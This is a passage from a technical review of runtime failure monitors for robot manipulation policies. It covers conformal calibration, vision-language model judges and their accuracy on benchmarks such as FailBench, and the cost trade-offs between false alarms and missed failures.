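Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change. It helps in practice because some likely changes are easy to rehearse. Putting a plush toy on the table, for example, takes a few seconds, although the robot still has to repeat the task.

### Adjusting the threshold during deployment

An operator could also check whether the calibration still fits. For each new successful rollout, the monitor can calculate the share of calibration rollouts that scored at least as high. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, scores have risen and false alarms have probably become more frequent.

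*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that tests of this kind can miss a drastic change. Its example uses pairs of correlated numbers, *x* and *y*, and a score for how likely *y* is given *x*. When the centre of the data moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the evidence of a change grew beyond a factor of 10²⁵⁵. But the test detected no change when the centre moved much further, to (20, 10), because *y* still depended on *x* in the same way.

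The missed change doesn't affect the guarantee, because the false-alarm rate stays the same if the distribution of scores does. If a world model predicts images in a new kitchen as accurately as in the old one, a threshold on its prediction error keeps the intended false-alarm rate on successful rollouts. But failures in the new kitchen may produce lower scores than before, and the test wouldn't reveal that. An attacker who chooses the robot's inputs also breaks the exchangeability assumption and, as Hallberg Szabadváry notes, might be able to design a change that the test can't detect.

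The threshold could instead adapt by itself. In a simple version, it rises by 0.095 after every false alarm and falls by 0.005 after every successful rollout without an alarm. These steps balance when 5% of successful rollouts cause an alarm, whatever the distribution of scores. Xu and colleagues, Ward and colleagues, and Podolinsky and colleagues all propose some form of adaptive calibration, but none of them tests it. Recalibrating the probe of Podolinsky and colleagues takes less than 2 milliseconds, so computing time isn't the obstacle.

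False alarms are hard to identify. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the rollout would have succeeded, so the rule never gets the data it needs to raise the threshold. To collect that data, the operator would have to let some rollouts continue after an alarm, which is reasonable when the robot is folding a towel but not when it is holding a glass over the edge of a table.

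## Language and vision-language models as monitors

A VLM can start monitoring a task without any successful rollouts of it, whereas a conformal threshold requires at least 19 for a 5% false-alarm bound. The operator describes the task in a sentence or two. The model receives this text with images from the robot's cameras and outputs a written assessment of whether the attempt is going well.

The description helps most when the robot moves smoothly but fails the task, for example by setting the nut down beside the peg. The VLM can compare the description with the image, which shows the nut on the table instead of on the peg.

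Two early examples date from 2023. *REFLECT*, by Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song, summarises a robot's recorded experience so that a language model can explain a failure and suggest a correction. Its failure dataset, RoboFail, later became a common test for other monitors. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, by Yuqing Du and colleagues, fine-tuned a VLM to judge whether a whole attempt had succeeded. According to Agia and colleagues, this took on the order of 100,000 human-labelled trajectories.

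### Asking for a verdict during the rollout

Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built around STAC, also queries a VLM while the robot is working, without training the VLM for this purpose. The prompt contains a description of the task, the model's role as a runtime monitor, the elapsed time, and the time limit. The model also receives a video made of images taken at regular intervals since the rollout began. It reasons step by step in text, then concludes with "ok" or "failure".

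The times are included because a slow robot and a failing one can look alike. In a 24-second task, a nut halfway to the peg is a concern after 22 seconds but not after 5.

Agia and colleagues tested this on Close Box, where two robots fold down the lids of a box. Every column of the table except the last combines results for normal and rescaled boxes.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean detection time, rescaled boxes |
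|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one image | 100% | 100% | 23.2 s |
| GPT-4o, video | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o, video) | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |

With a single image, GPT-4o classified every rollout as a failure. With video, it classified 91% of successful rollouts correctly. Video may have helped because a single image of a half-closed box doesn't show whether the lid is still moving.

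Adding the VLM to STAC to form Sentinel lowered the share of rollouts classified correctly in this test from 96% to 91%. STAC had already caught nearly all the failures, so the VLM mainly added false alarms. Most of these failures were erratic, and Agia and colleagues note that such failures are visually subtle.

The VLM does much better when the policy fails consistently. In tests where the changes mostly kept the policy from making progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. Sentinel, which lets either STAC or the VLM stop the robot, detected 93%, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. These tests used GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for the task of covering an object with a cloth. If Agia and colleagues chose the model for each task after comparing results, the 93% figure somewhat overstates Sentinel's detection rate.

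In the chair-pushing test on a real robot, GPT-4o caught 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 successful runs. STAC caught 8 failures and raised one false alarm. Used together, they caught all 10 failures with one false alarm. Agia and colleagues suggest that VLMs may perform better on photographs than on a simulator's rendered images.

When either monitor can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two false-alarm rates and the errors are independent, the combined rate is

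*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)

For rates of 6% and 9% this gives 14%, close to the 13% in the table. The conformal bound on STAC's false alarms doesn't cover the combination, because the VLM gives a verdict instead of a score and so has no threshold to calibrate.

The VLM is also slow. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond to a video query. If the monitor sent the video 21 seconds into a Close Box rollout, the answer would arrive 11 seconds after the 24-second limit. Agia and colleagues argue that the delay matters less when the robot is failing to make progress, because that needs no urgent response. But a simple time limit would detect a stalled arm sooner. The VLM is more useful when the robot finishes on schedule with the nut in the wrong place, which a timer can't detect.

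### Making failures by changing the motion

General-purpose VLMs were probably trained on few examples of robot failures, and real failures are slow to collect. Several teams therefore produce failures from successful demonstrations and fine-tune a VLM on them.

In a simulator, they can change the motion itself. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, started with demonstrations of 79 simulated tasks, each a series of keyframes that the arm passes through. Their software changes the demonstration at one or more keyframes to produce one of seven failures:

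- the gripper reaches the object but doesn't close
- the grip loosens on the way
- the gripper goes to the wrong position
- the gripper turns to the wrong angle
- the gripper doesn't turn at all
- the robot performs the steps in the wrong order
- the robot handles the wrong object

The simulator's success check confirms that the changed motion fails. Because the software made the change, it can also generate the explanation, for example that the gripper rotated to the wrong angle. This process produced 49,000 image-question pairs. Duan and colleagues mixed them with general questions about images so that the model would keep its broader abilities.

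The resulting model, AHA, takes a single image with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe so far. It outputs whether the current step succeeded and, if not, why. The larger of its two versions has 13 billion parameters.

| Test data | AHA | GPT-4o with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Another simulator | 100% | 97.1% |
| Real robot (RoboFail) | 64.3% | 57.1% |

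These accuracies may not reflect how often the models raise false alarms. Three of the other VLMs in the comparison scored exactly 0% on RoboFail. If the test had contained both successes and failures, even a model that always gave the same answer would have got some right, so either nearly all the examples were failures or those models gave no usable answers. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes the AHA dataset as containing only failures, and a model could score 100% on such data by answering "no" every time.

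Duan and colleagues also report that AHA's feedback raised task success by an average of 21.4% compared with GPT-4 models across three uses: writing reward functions, planning, and checking whether each step of a task had succeeded. The last use is the closest to monitoring, and the improvement there was about 5%.

### Making failures by changing the instruction

Grislain and colleagues create failure examples from real recordings by replacing the instruction, which is easy to change, unlike the recorded motion. For example, they pair a recording of a robot lifting a red block with the instruction "lift the blue block". The new instruction always comes from the same type of task, so the model has to attend to details such as colour or direction of rotation. Half of the examples keep their original instruction and count as successes.

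This method needs no extra robot time, and it produces examples of the smooth, confident mistakes that STAC tends to miss. But every recording shows a robot doing something competently, so the training data contain no examples of failures such as a slipped nut.

I-FailSense starts from a VLM with 3 billion parameters. Grislain and colleagues first fine-tune it to answer "success" or "fail", then freeze it and train three small classifiers on its activations at different depths. The final answer is a majority vote in which each classifier's output counts once and the VLM's counts twice, so the VLM's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

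The rates in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that Grislain and colleagues report. Qwen2.5-VL is an open model with 7 billion parameters. Neither it nor GPT-4o had any extra training for this test.

| Test data and model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, I-FailSense | 87% | 6% | 91% |
| Simulation, Qwen2.5-VL | 41% | 8% | 68% |
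| Simulation, GPT-4o | 94% | 75% | 58% |
| Real robot, I-FailSense | 79% | 30% | 74% |
| Real robot, Qwen2.5-VL | 91% | 40% | 75% |
| Real robot, GPT-4o | 95% | 79% | 58% |

Fine-tuning made a large difference in simulation. On real recordings, even the best version of I-FailSense, whose classifiers were trained on real recordings, was no more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning, though I-FailSense is less than half the size. With classifiers trained only in simulation, its accuracy was 62%. GPT-4o had the highest detection rate in both tests, but it also flagged at least three in four successes as failures.

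I-FailSense also caught 89% of 400 simulated failures modelled on those of AHA. Most were control errors, such as slips and missed grasps, which were absent from its training. Grislain and colleagues suggest that detecting both kinds of failure requires the same comparison between the instruction and the motion. The test included no successful runs, so it doesn't measure the model's false alarm rate.

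### Reasoning before the verdict

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, used both methods to make more than 36,000 examples, about 31,000 for training. In simulation, they changed the motion, for example so that the gripper closed beside the object. For real recordings, they changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They also made more successful examples by reversing recordings, so that opening a drawer became closing it. Guardian checks the plan before the robot moves as well as the result of each step, so some of the examples are faulty plans, such as one with a missing step.

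Guardian also trains on written reasoning. A larger VLM receives the images, the object positions, the robot's state and, for failures, the reason for the failure. It writes a step-by-step analysis averaging about 118 tokens. Guardian, which has 8 billion parameters, learns to produce a similar analysis before its verdict. The larger model is given the answer beforehand, so its analysis justifies that answer.

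The next table gives the accuracy at judging whether a step succeeded. RoboVQA includes recordings of people as well as robots.

| Test data | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% |

The tie on UR5-Fail matters because that set contains rollouts of an autonomous policy, whereas people steered the robot for RoboFail. In one UR5-Fail example, Guardian classified a grasp as successful although the robot had missed the plate.

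Pacaud and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with Sentinel's prompt, and its accuracy on RoboVQA fell from 79% to 66%. They attribute the drop to the prompt constraining the model's reasoning. However, Agia and colleagues designed the prompt for video of an unfinished task with a time limit, so this test did not quite match its intended use.

Training only on simulated failures did little to improve accuracy on real robots. Where a test includes both plans and completed steps, the table shows the average accuracy across the two.

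| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulation only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

AHA and I-FailSense combine all views into one picture. Guardian's accuracy on completed steps rose from 74% to 83% when it received each image separately instead.

Reasoning improves the verdict but takes time. These figures are averages over all of Guardian's test sets, on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

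| Training and use | Accuracy, completed steps | Accuracy, plans | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 80% | 78% | 0.68 s |
| Reasoning in training only | 81% | 83% | 0.68 s |
| Reasoning in training and use | 83% | 84% | 4.3 s |

Training with reasoning but answering directly keeps most of the benefit for plans without slowing the answer. Even the 0.68 seconds a direct answer takes is long for a moving robot, but Guardian compares images from before and after each step, so the robot can wait between steps. Over a ten-step task, the waits total about 7 seconds without reasoning and 43 seconds with it.

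Guardian needs a signal that a step has ended. Pacaud and colleagues tested it with a system that provides this signal, because a language model divides the task into steps and a separate controller carries them out. A VLA that maps images directly to action chunks doesn't provide one. Guardian also can't detect that the nut has slipped early in a step until the step is over.

### Writing the checks as code

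A language model can also write rules for a new instruction as code, which the robot then runs without querying the model again. In *Code-as-Monitor*, by Zhou and colleagues, a VLM works out the task's constraints and writes code that checks them against the camera images as the robot moves.

For the nut task, such a program might use two facts, held(nut) and on(nut, peg). It waits until held(nut) becomes true and then false again. If on(nut, peg) isn't true one second later, it raises an alarm. This check would catch a nut that slips on the way and one that the robot sets down beside the peg. It would miss a tilted nut if the code considered only the position of the nut's centre.

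In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write detectors of this kind. They collected 50 to 200 simulated rollouts of a policy for each task. The agent reviewed a sample of the failures, grouped those that got stuck at the same step in the same way, and wrote a detector for each group. Each detector follows the facts over time and marks the moment the failure pattern first appears. Other programs then generate corrections from that moment, and the policy trains on these corrections.

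The table shows the share of failed rollouts that the detectors assigned to the right group.

| Simulator | Original policy | Retrained policy, same detectors | Retrained policy, revised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The retrained policy failed in different ways, so the old detectors missed many of its failures until the agent revised the detectors. Detector code written by a model therefore needs updating when the policy changes, just as a probe does, even though the code reads only the state of the scene and not the policy's internals.

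Qi and colleagues ran the detectors on recordings. Live use would be harder for two reasons. First, the detectors get object positions and facts such as held(nut) from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors, as PLANEX did half a century ago. Second, the policy often recovers without help. In the final RoboTwin tests, a targeted failure pattern occurred in 19% of episodes, but in only 31% of those did the policy fail because it never recovered from the pattern. A robot that stopped at every match would often interrupt an attempt that was going to succeed.

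### Labelling demonstrations in advance

A VLM can also help before deployment by labelling demonstrations for a smaller, faster monitor. RAFAIL, which monitors pairs of objects, uses a VLM to label which pairs matter at each stage of the task.

Importance has no natural scale, so Schneider and colleagues don't ask the VLM for a number. They show it two short clips of four frames each and ask in which one a given pair matters more. A small network then learns a score *r* between 0 and 1 that agrees with these comparisons. Its loss for a pair of clips is

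*L* = log(1 + exp(−*y*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/τ))

Here *y* is 1 if the pair matters more in the second clip and −1 if it matters more in the first, and τ determines how sharply the loss responds. Suppose the robot reaches for a cup in the first clip and tilts it over a bowl in the second. The cup-bowl pair matters more in the second clip, so *y* is 1. If τ is 0.1, scores of 0.3 and 0.6 give a loss of about 0.05, while swapping them gives about 3.05. A separate term keeps the scores close when the VLM judges the pair equally important in both clips.

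The network then labels every frame of the demonstrations for the policy to train on. When Schneider and colleagues multiplied each novelty score by the pair's importance instead of ignoring unimportant pairs, the false-alarm rate fell from 11.6% to zero, but the detection rate fell from 58.5% to 37.8%.

Each alarm also identifies a pair of objects. Among the detected failures, this pair matched the one people had marked as the cause 93% of the time for placing a cylinder in a bowl, and 68% to 69% of the time for pouring and for standing up a cup.

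Unlike a VLM, however, RAFAIL doesn't compare the final result with the instruction. Its labels tell the monitor which objects to check, but the alarm still depends on novelty. A new task also requires new demonstrations and labels, not just a new instruction.

### A fast check before a slow one

A robot can also save the slow model for unusual moments. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha and colleagues proposed this for robots such as drones and self-driving cars. A language model first turns a description of the current scene into an embedding. This is fast because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The monitor compares the embedding with stored ones from normal operation, and one way to score the scene is

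*s* = 1 − maxᵢ cos(**e**, **e**ᵢ)

where **e** is the new embedding, the **e**ᵢ are the stored ones, and cos is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. If the most similar stored scene has a cosine of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If the best match is only 0.70, the score is 0.30.

When the score is too high, a slower model reasons about whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the robot's planner chooses only movements that keep every fallback possible. A drone, for example, wouldn't fly past its last landing site while it waited for an answer.

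Rolland and colleagues' filter for robot arms has a similar structure, with a novelty score based on image patches and a VLM that decides whether the change is harmless. Both systems raise an alarm only if the slow model confirms what the fast check flagged, whereas in Sentinel either monitor can raise an alarm on its own. Suppose a fast check flags 90% of failures and 40% of successes, a VLM flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes, and their errors are independent.

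| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag the rollout | 72% | 4% |
| Either can flag the rollout | 98% | 46% |

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm makes sense when one is a novelty score that often rises after harmless changes. If both have few false alarms, as with STAC and GPT-4o, letting either one raise the alarm works better.

If the VLM runs only after the fast check has flagged something, it is never queried about failures that look normal, such as buttons pressed in the wrong order. It might have caught these because it has the instruction. Querying the VLM when the robot appears to have finished, regardless of the fast check's result, would catch some of these failures but add one slow query per rollout.

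## How reliable vision-language judges are

The accuracies reported for AHA, I-FailSense and Guardian come mostly from tests that their developers built or chose. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen VLM judges on recordings from many independent sources. Each judge received an instruction and a recording of a finished attempt, and classified the attempt as a success or failure.

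### One question, fourteen sources

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from twelve real-robot datasets and two simulated ones. Each attempt keeps the label from its original source. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a policy or a human operator was trying to do the task. In most of the others, someone made a mistake on purpose or altered a successful recording.

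The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, averaged over the sources. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, reached 75%, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B each reached 69%. Two models trained for general robot work, but not for failure detection, scored 61% and 54%.

These averages hide large differences between sources. The table shows six of the real-robot ones.

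| Source | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, deliberate mistakes by an operator | 60 | 90% | 95% |
| PhAIL, a policy moving items between bins | 80 | 89% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, a policy picking, placing and pushing | 139 | 84% | 79% |
| ArmnetBench, a policy on low-cost arms | 300 | 71% | 78% |
| RH20T, human operators on many kinds of task | 300 | 60% | 71% |
| REASSEMBLE, human operators assembling parts | 124 | 60% | 58% |

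Gemini leads Gemma by 22 points on PhAIL but trails it by 11 on RH20T, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which judge will work better on a particular robot. Some of the variation is noise, since PhAIL has only 13 successes and changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by about 4 points.

### Motion is easy to see and contact is not

On REASSEMBLE, where people steer a robot arm through tasks on a standard assembly board, no judge scored above 60%, and the thirteen judges averaged 52%. With 124 attempts, the sampling error is about 4 points, so even the best result is not far above chance.

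Navasardyan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of evidence each task requires. If the robot picks up the wrong object, the image shows which object moved. If a peg stops just short of its hole, or the gripper closes beside the part, judging the outcome depends on whether two surfaces touch, and that difference may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. A nut resting on the rim of its peg would be a similar case.

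The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The team read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and nobody labelled the attempts by whether they depended on contact. Assembly could also be hard because it involves small parts and knowledge of the particular board. The 60% ceiling is approximate too, since Gemma reached 61% when the team reran it with more deterministic settings.

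Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which FailBench doesn't use. A force sensor could detect some contacts that a camera misses, so the results don't show how well a judge could do with all the data the robot collects.

### When in doubt, success

Gemma's written reasoning shows how some of the errors arise. Gemma often identifies the uncertain point correctly but still calls the attempt a success. After one failed attempt at stacking, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple never reappears, yet Gemma wrote that it was clearly visible in the bowl. In a third, Gemma received views from three cameras and answered "success". Some grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers in one view, but the other two show them still on the table.

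This bias makes a monitor miss failures. Of 30 failed real-robot episodes from RoboFail, Gemini detected 12 in the main test and 17 in a rerun with more deterministic settings.

Some judges have the opposite bias. Two of the specialised detectors in FailBench classified nearly everything as a failure, and in tests by Grislain and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged at least three in four successes as failures. An operator therefore has to measure both the missed-failure rate and the false-alarm rate for the particular model and prompt.

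Navasardyan and colleagues also say that more reasoning doesn't remove the bias. Their evidence is that Gemma's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. This makes it unlikely that the errors on hard cases came simply from too little reasoning. But the team didn't vary the amount of reasoning on the same recordings, and a difficult recording could lead to both longer reasoning and a wrong answer. Pacaud and colleagues did compare Guardian with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning helped by about 3 points on completed steps.

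### Specialists that lost to their own base models

Five of the thirteen judges are VLMs fine-tuned to evaluate robot attempts. One is from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), which presents two models trained to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, as a reward signal for reinforcement learning. On the paper's own benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes, the two ranked first and fourth of 22 models, ahead of much larger ones.

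In FailBench, all five did worse than the general-purpose models they started from, although in two cases the difference is negligible.

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Fine-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| I-FailSense | PaliGemma 2 3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

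Some of the strong published results came from unbalanced tests. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on real recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same dataset, it flagged all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. A judge with those error rates would score 81.1% on the original test, so a model could roughly match the published figure by nearly always answering "failure".

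Guardian came closer to its reported results. It scored 74% on UR5-Fail and 85% on failures made from the BridgeData V2 recordings, where Pacaud and colleagues had reported 77% and 85%. Its base model scored only 58% and 56% on these two sources. On the other eleven sources, however, Guardian averaged 59.6%, below its base model's 63.9%.

The two FailBench sources on which Guardian scores well both come from its own developers. They are also the only two that consist of images from the start and end of an attempt, the format Guardian was trained on. The other sources supply video, so Guardian's lower scores on them may come partly from the unfamiliar format, as well as from new robots and tasks.

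Where the set-up does match, fine-tuning can help a great deal. Pacaud and colleagues had a real robot check each step with a VLM and retry when the VLM reported a failure. Under normal conditions, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a VLM, 28 of 60 with the untuned base model and 44 of 60 with Guardian, the fine-tuned model. The untuned model lowered the success rate because it could not reliably tell successes from failures.

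### Learning how a failure was made

A model trained on artificial failures can learn to recognise how they were made instead of the failure itself, because their labels depend on the method used to make them. For example, some of Guardian's training failures reuse the first image as the last, so a model could spot all of these by checking whether the two images are identical. That check would miss a real failed grasp, in which the arm moves and the final image differs from the first.

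Other methods of creating failure examples can leave different traces. Lee and colleagues cut successful videos short to create partial failures, so a model might learn that an arm still moving at the end means failure. But after a real slip, the arm may finish its routine and return to rest with an empty gripper. When a language model rewrites an instruction so that it no longer matches the video, the new sentence may have a recognisable style. Withholding the images could test for this, because a judge that still did better than chance would be relying on the wording.

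FailBench doesn't test directly for such shortcuts. Among its real-robot sources, Gemini averaged about 8 points lower on the six with natural failures than on the four with staged or artificial ones, and Gemma about 10 points lower. This suggests that staged or artificial failures are easier to see, although the tasks also differ between the two groups. Guardian's 16-point gain over its base model on UR5-Fail is evidence that it learned more than shortcuts, because a policy produced those failures on its own.

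Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) relied less on artificial failures in *Robometer* by adding real ones. They trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learned to tell which of two videos showed the task done better, so nobody had to score how far each failed attempt got. The training still included some artificial failures, made by playing videos backwards or pairing them with the wrong instructions.

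### The same video in other words

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the operator phrases the task. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* by pairing each of 2,390 real-robot recordings with about nine equivalent instructions. For example, they reworded "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" as "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The models scored progress from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 counted as failure and 4 or 5 as success.

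The table shows the share of recordings that a model classified as a failure under one wording and a success under another. The ranges cover three ways of rewriting the instruction.

| Model | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27–33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5–16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3–11% |

Nine wordings give many chances for a contradiction. A single rewording changed Gemini's original verdict in 10% to 14% of cases. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help.

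RoboReward's consistency is an advantage of fine-tuning, but Jeung and colleagues took their recordings from RoboReward's own benchmark, so the model was judging familiar kinds of recordings. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always answering "failure".

### Cropping and voting

Navasardyan and colleagues tried to improve the judges without retraining them. In one method, a model takes four frames and the instruction and draws a rectangle around the area that should show the outcome. The judge sees only that area of the images from each fixed camera.

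With Gemini in both roles, balanced accuracy rose by about 2.3 points, from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain was 11 points, on one of the simulated sources, and the gain on REASSEMBLE was only 2 points. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out the rest of the image worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop worked less well. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than from showing the contact up close.

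A majority vote of the three best judges reached 78% accuracy, against 76% for the best judge alone, at about three times the cost. Judges with accuracies of 77%, 75% and 69% would reach about 83% by voting if their errors were independent. The smaller gain means that they often misjudge the same attempts. On REASSEMBLE, the vote scored only 55%.

### The models of late 2026

FailBench doesn't include the strongest models now available. Chen (2026) tested several of them in *RoboJev*, along with a new open judge also called RoboJev. One test used 268 rollouts from ArmnetBench, and the other used 459 from other labs and robots. The RoboJev judge's training included ArmnetBench but not the other labs' set-ups.

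| Judge | Images per attempt | ArmnetBench | Other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| RoboJev | 10, plus any final side views | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | 10, plus any final side views | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| Robometer | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The new general-purpose models did far better on ArmnetBench than Gemini 3 Flash (71%) and Gemma (78%) did in FailBench. But the samples differ, because FailBench used one strong policy while Chen used seven, and weaker policies may fail more obviously. The new models show no clear progress on the other labs' recordings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83% on a FailBench source drawn from the same collection, with ambiguous clips left out. The newer models saw only four images, which may have lowered their scores.

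Like the earlier specialists, RoboJev gains on the familiar robots, by 7 points, and loses elsewhere, by about 1. The loss might have been larger without a training penalty that kept the model's answers close to its base model's on some of the data. A version trained without this penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 on the other labs' recordings, compared with 0.890 for the released model and 0.900 for the base model. Each version was trained only once.

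Part of the problem on new robots is the threshold. RoboJev doesn't write out an answer. It compares the scores *z* that the model gives to the words "true" and "false", and converts them into a probability of success:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*(true) − *z*(false)) / 0.9))

If "true" scores 2 points higher, *p* is about 0.90. All the balanced accuracies in the table use a cut-off of 0.5. Robometer ranked the attempts in the other labs' recordings much better than its balanced accuracy of 59.8% suggests, with an AUROC of 0.818. An operator with some labelled local attempts could choose a better cut-off. Because 1 − *p* is a failure score, the operator could also apply conformal prediction to it.

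Some recordings don't show the outcome. One person reviewed 200 public robot videos for Chen's third test and found 65 too unclear to label. The judges' accuracies of about 93% on that test were measured only on the other 135.

### Judging an attempt before it ends

All of these tests use finished recordings. To compare their Hide-and-Seek probe with a VLM, Park and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge simulated OpenVLA rollouts as they unfolded. At each step, the VLM received frames from the rollout so far and answered whether the rollout was failing.

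| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.2% | 2.343 s |
| Hide-and-Seek | 84.3% | 0.001 s |

The VLM is far too slow for a moving arm, but speed may be the easier problem to solve, because RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per attempt on a faster graphics processor.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. Hide-and-Seek was trained on rollouts of the same policy, while the VLM was not. Park and colleagues counted a rollout as a failure if the VLM gave one "failure" verdict, so a single mistake in a long, successful rollout became a false alarm. Requiring several "failure" verdicts in a row might have raised the VLM's accuracy, but each extra verdict would have delayed the alarm by at least 2.3 seconds.

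## Measuring a monitor and choosing between false alarms and missed failures

Whether to wait for several "failure" verdicts before stopping the robot depends on how bad false alarms and missed failures are, and on how often the policy fails.

### What an alarm has to be worth

The cost rule from the Close Box example applies to any alarm. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pm*, where *p* is the probability that the rollout will fail and *m* is the cost of a failure. If stopping always averts the failure, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*, where *c* is the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

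*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

Suppose a needless stop wastes one minute of someone's time and a dropped glass takes 20 minutes to clean up. The robot should then stop whenever the probability of failure is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At 5%, 19 out of 20 stops are unnecessary, but stopping still wastes slightly less time on average than carrying on.

In practice, a fallback works only some of the time. If it averts a failure with probability *r*, stopping pays when

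*p* > *c* / (*c* + *rm*)

With the same costs, the break-even probability rises to 9.1% if the fallback works half the time and to 33% if it works one time in ten. This calculation assumes that a stop adds no cost when the rollout was going to fail anyway. If someone has to walk over to the robot after every alarm, at a cost *a*, the condition becomes *p* > *a* / (*rm*). If *a* is one minute and *m* is 20, no alarm is worth raising when the fallback works less than 5% of the time.

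The value of *r* also depends on when the alarm comes. It may be high while the gripper still holds the glass, but it is zero once the glass has hit the floor.

Most failure scores aren't probabilities, so an operator can't just set the threshold at 0.048. The score of SAFE's MLP, for example, can go far above 1. The operator can instead try several thresholds on labelled rollouts and add up the losses for each. The table shows these totals for 1,000 rollouts with invented detection rates, where a false alarm counts as 1, a missed failure counts as 20, and every true alarm is assumed to avert the failure.

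| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Loss if 10% of rollouts fail | Loss if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 200 |
| High | 60% | 1% | 809 | 90 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 245 | 70 |
| Low | 97% | 20% | 240 | 204 |

When 10% of rollouts fail, the low threshold is marginally the best. When 1% fail, it is worse than having no monitor.

Choosing by balanced accuracy would select the middle threshold in both cases, at 92.5% against 88.5% for the low one, because it weights the two error rates equally, regardless of how often failures happen or how bad each error is. Equal weighting is right only if a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm at a 10% failure rate, or 99 times as bad at a 1% failure rate.

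### The same monitor on a better policy

The failure rate also determines how many of the alarms are real. The next table shows this for 1,000 rollouts with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rollouts that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

If a new version of the policy succeeds in 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the number of false alarms hardly changes but the number of real alarms falls by 90%. The monitor works as well as before, but the share of alarms that are real drops from two in three to about one in six. Operators may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

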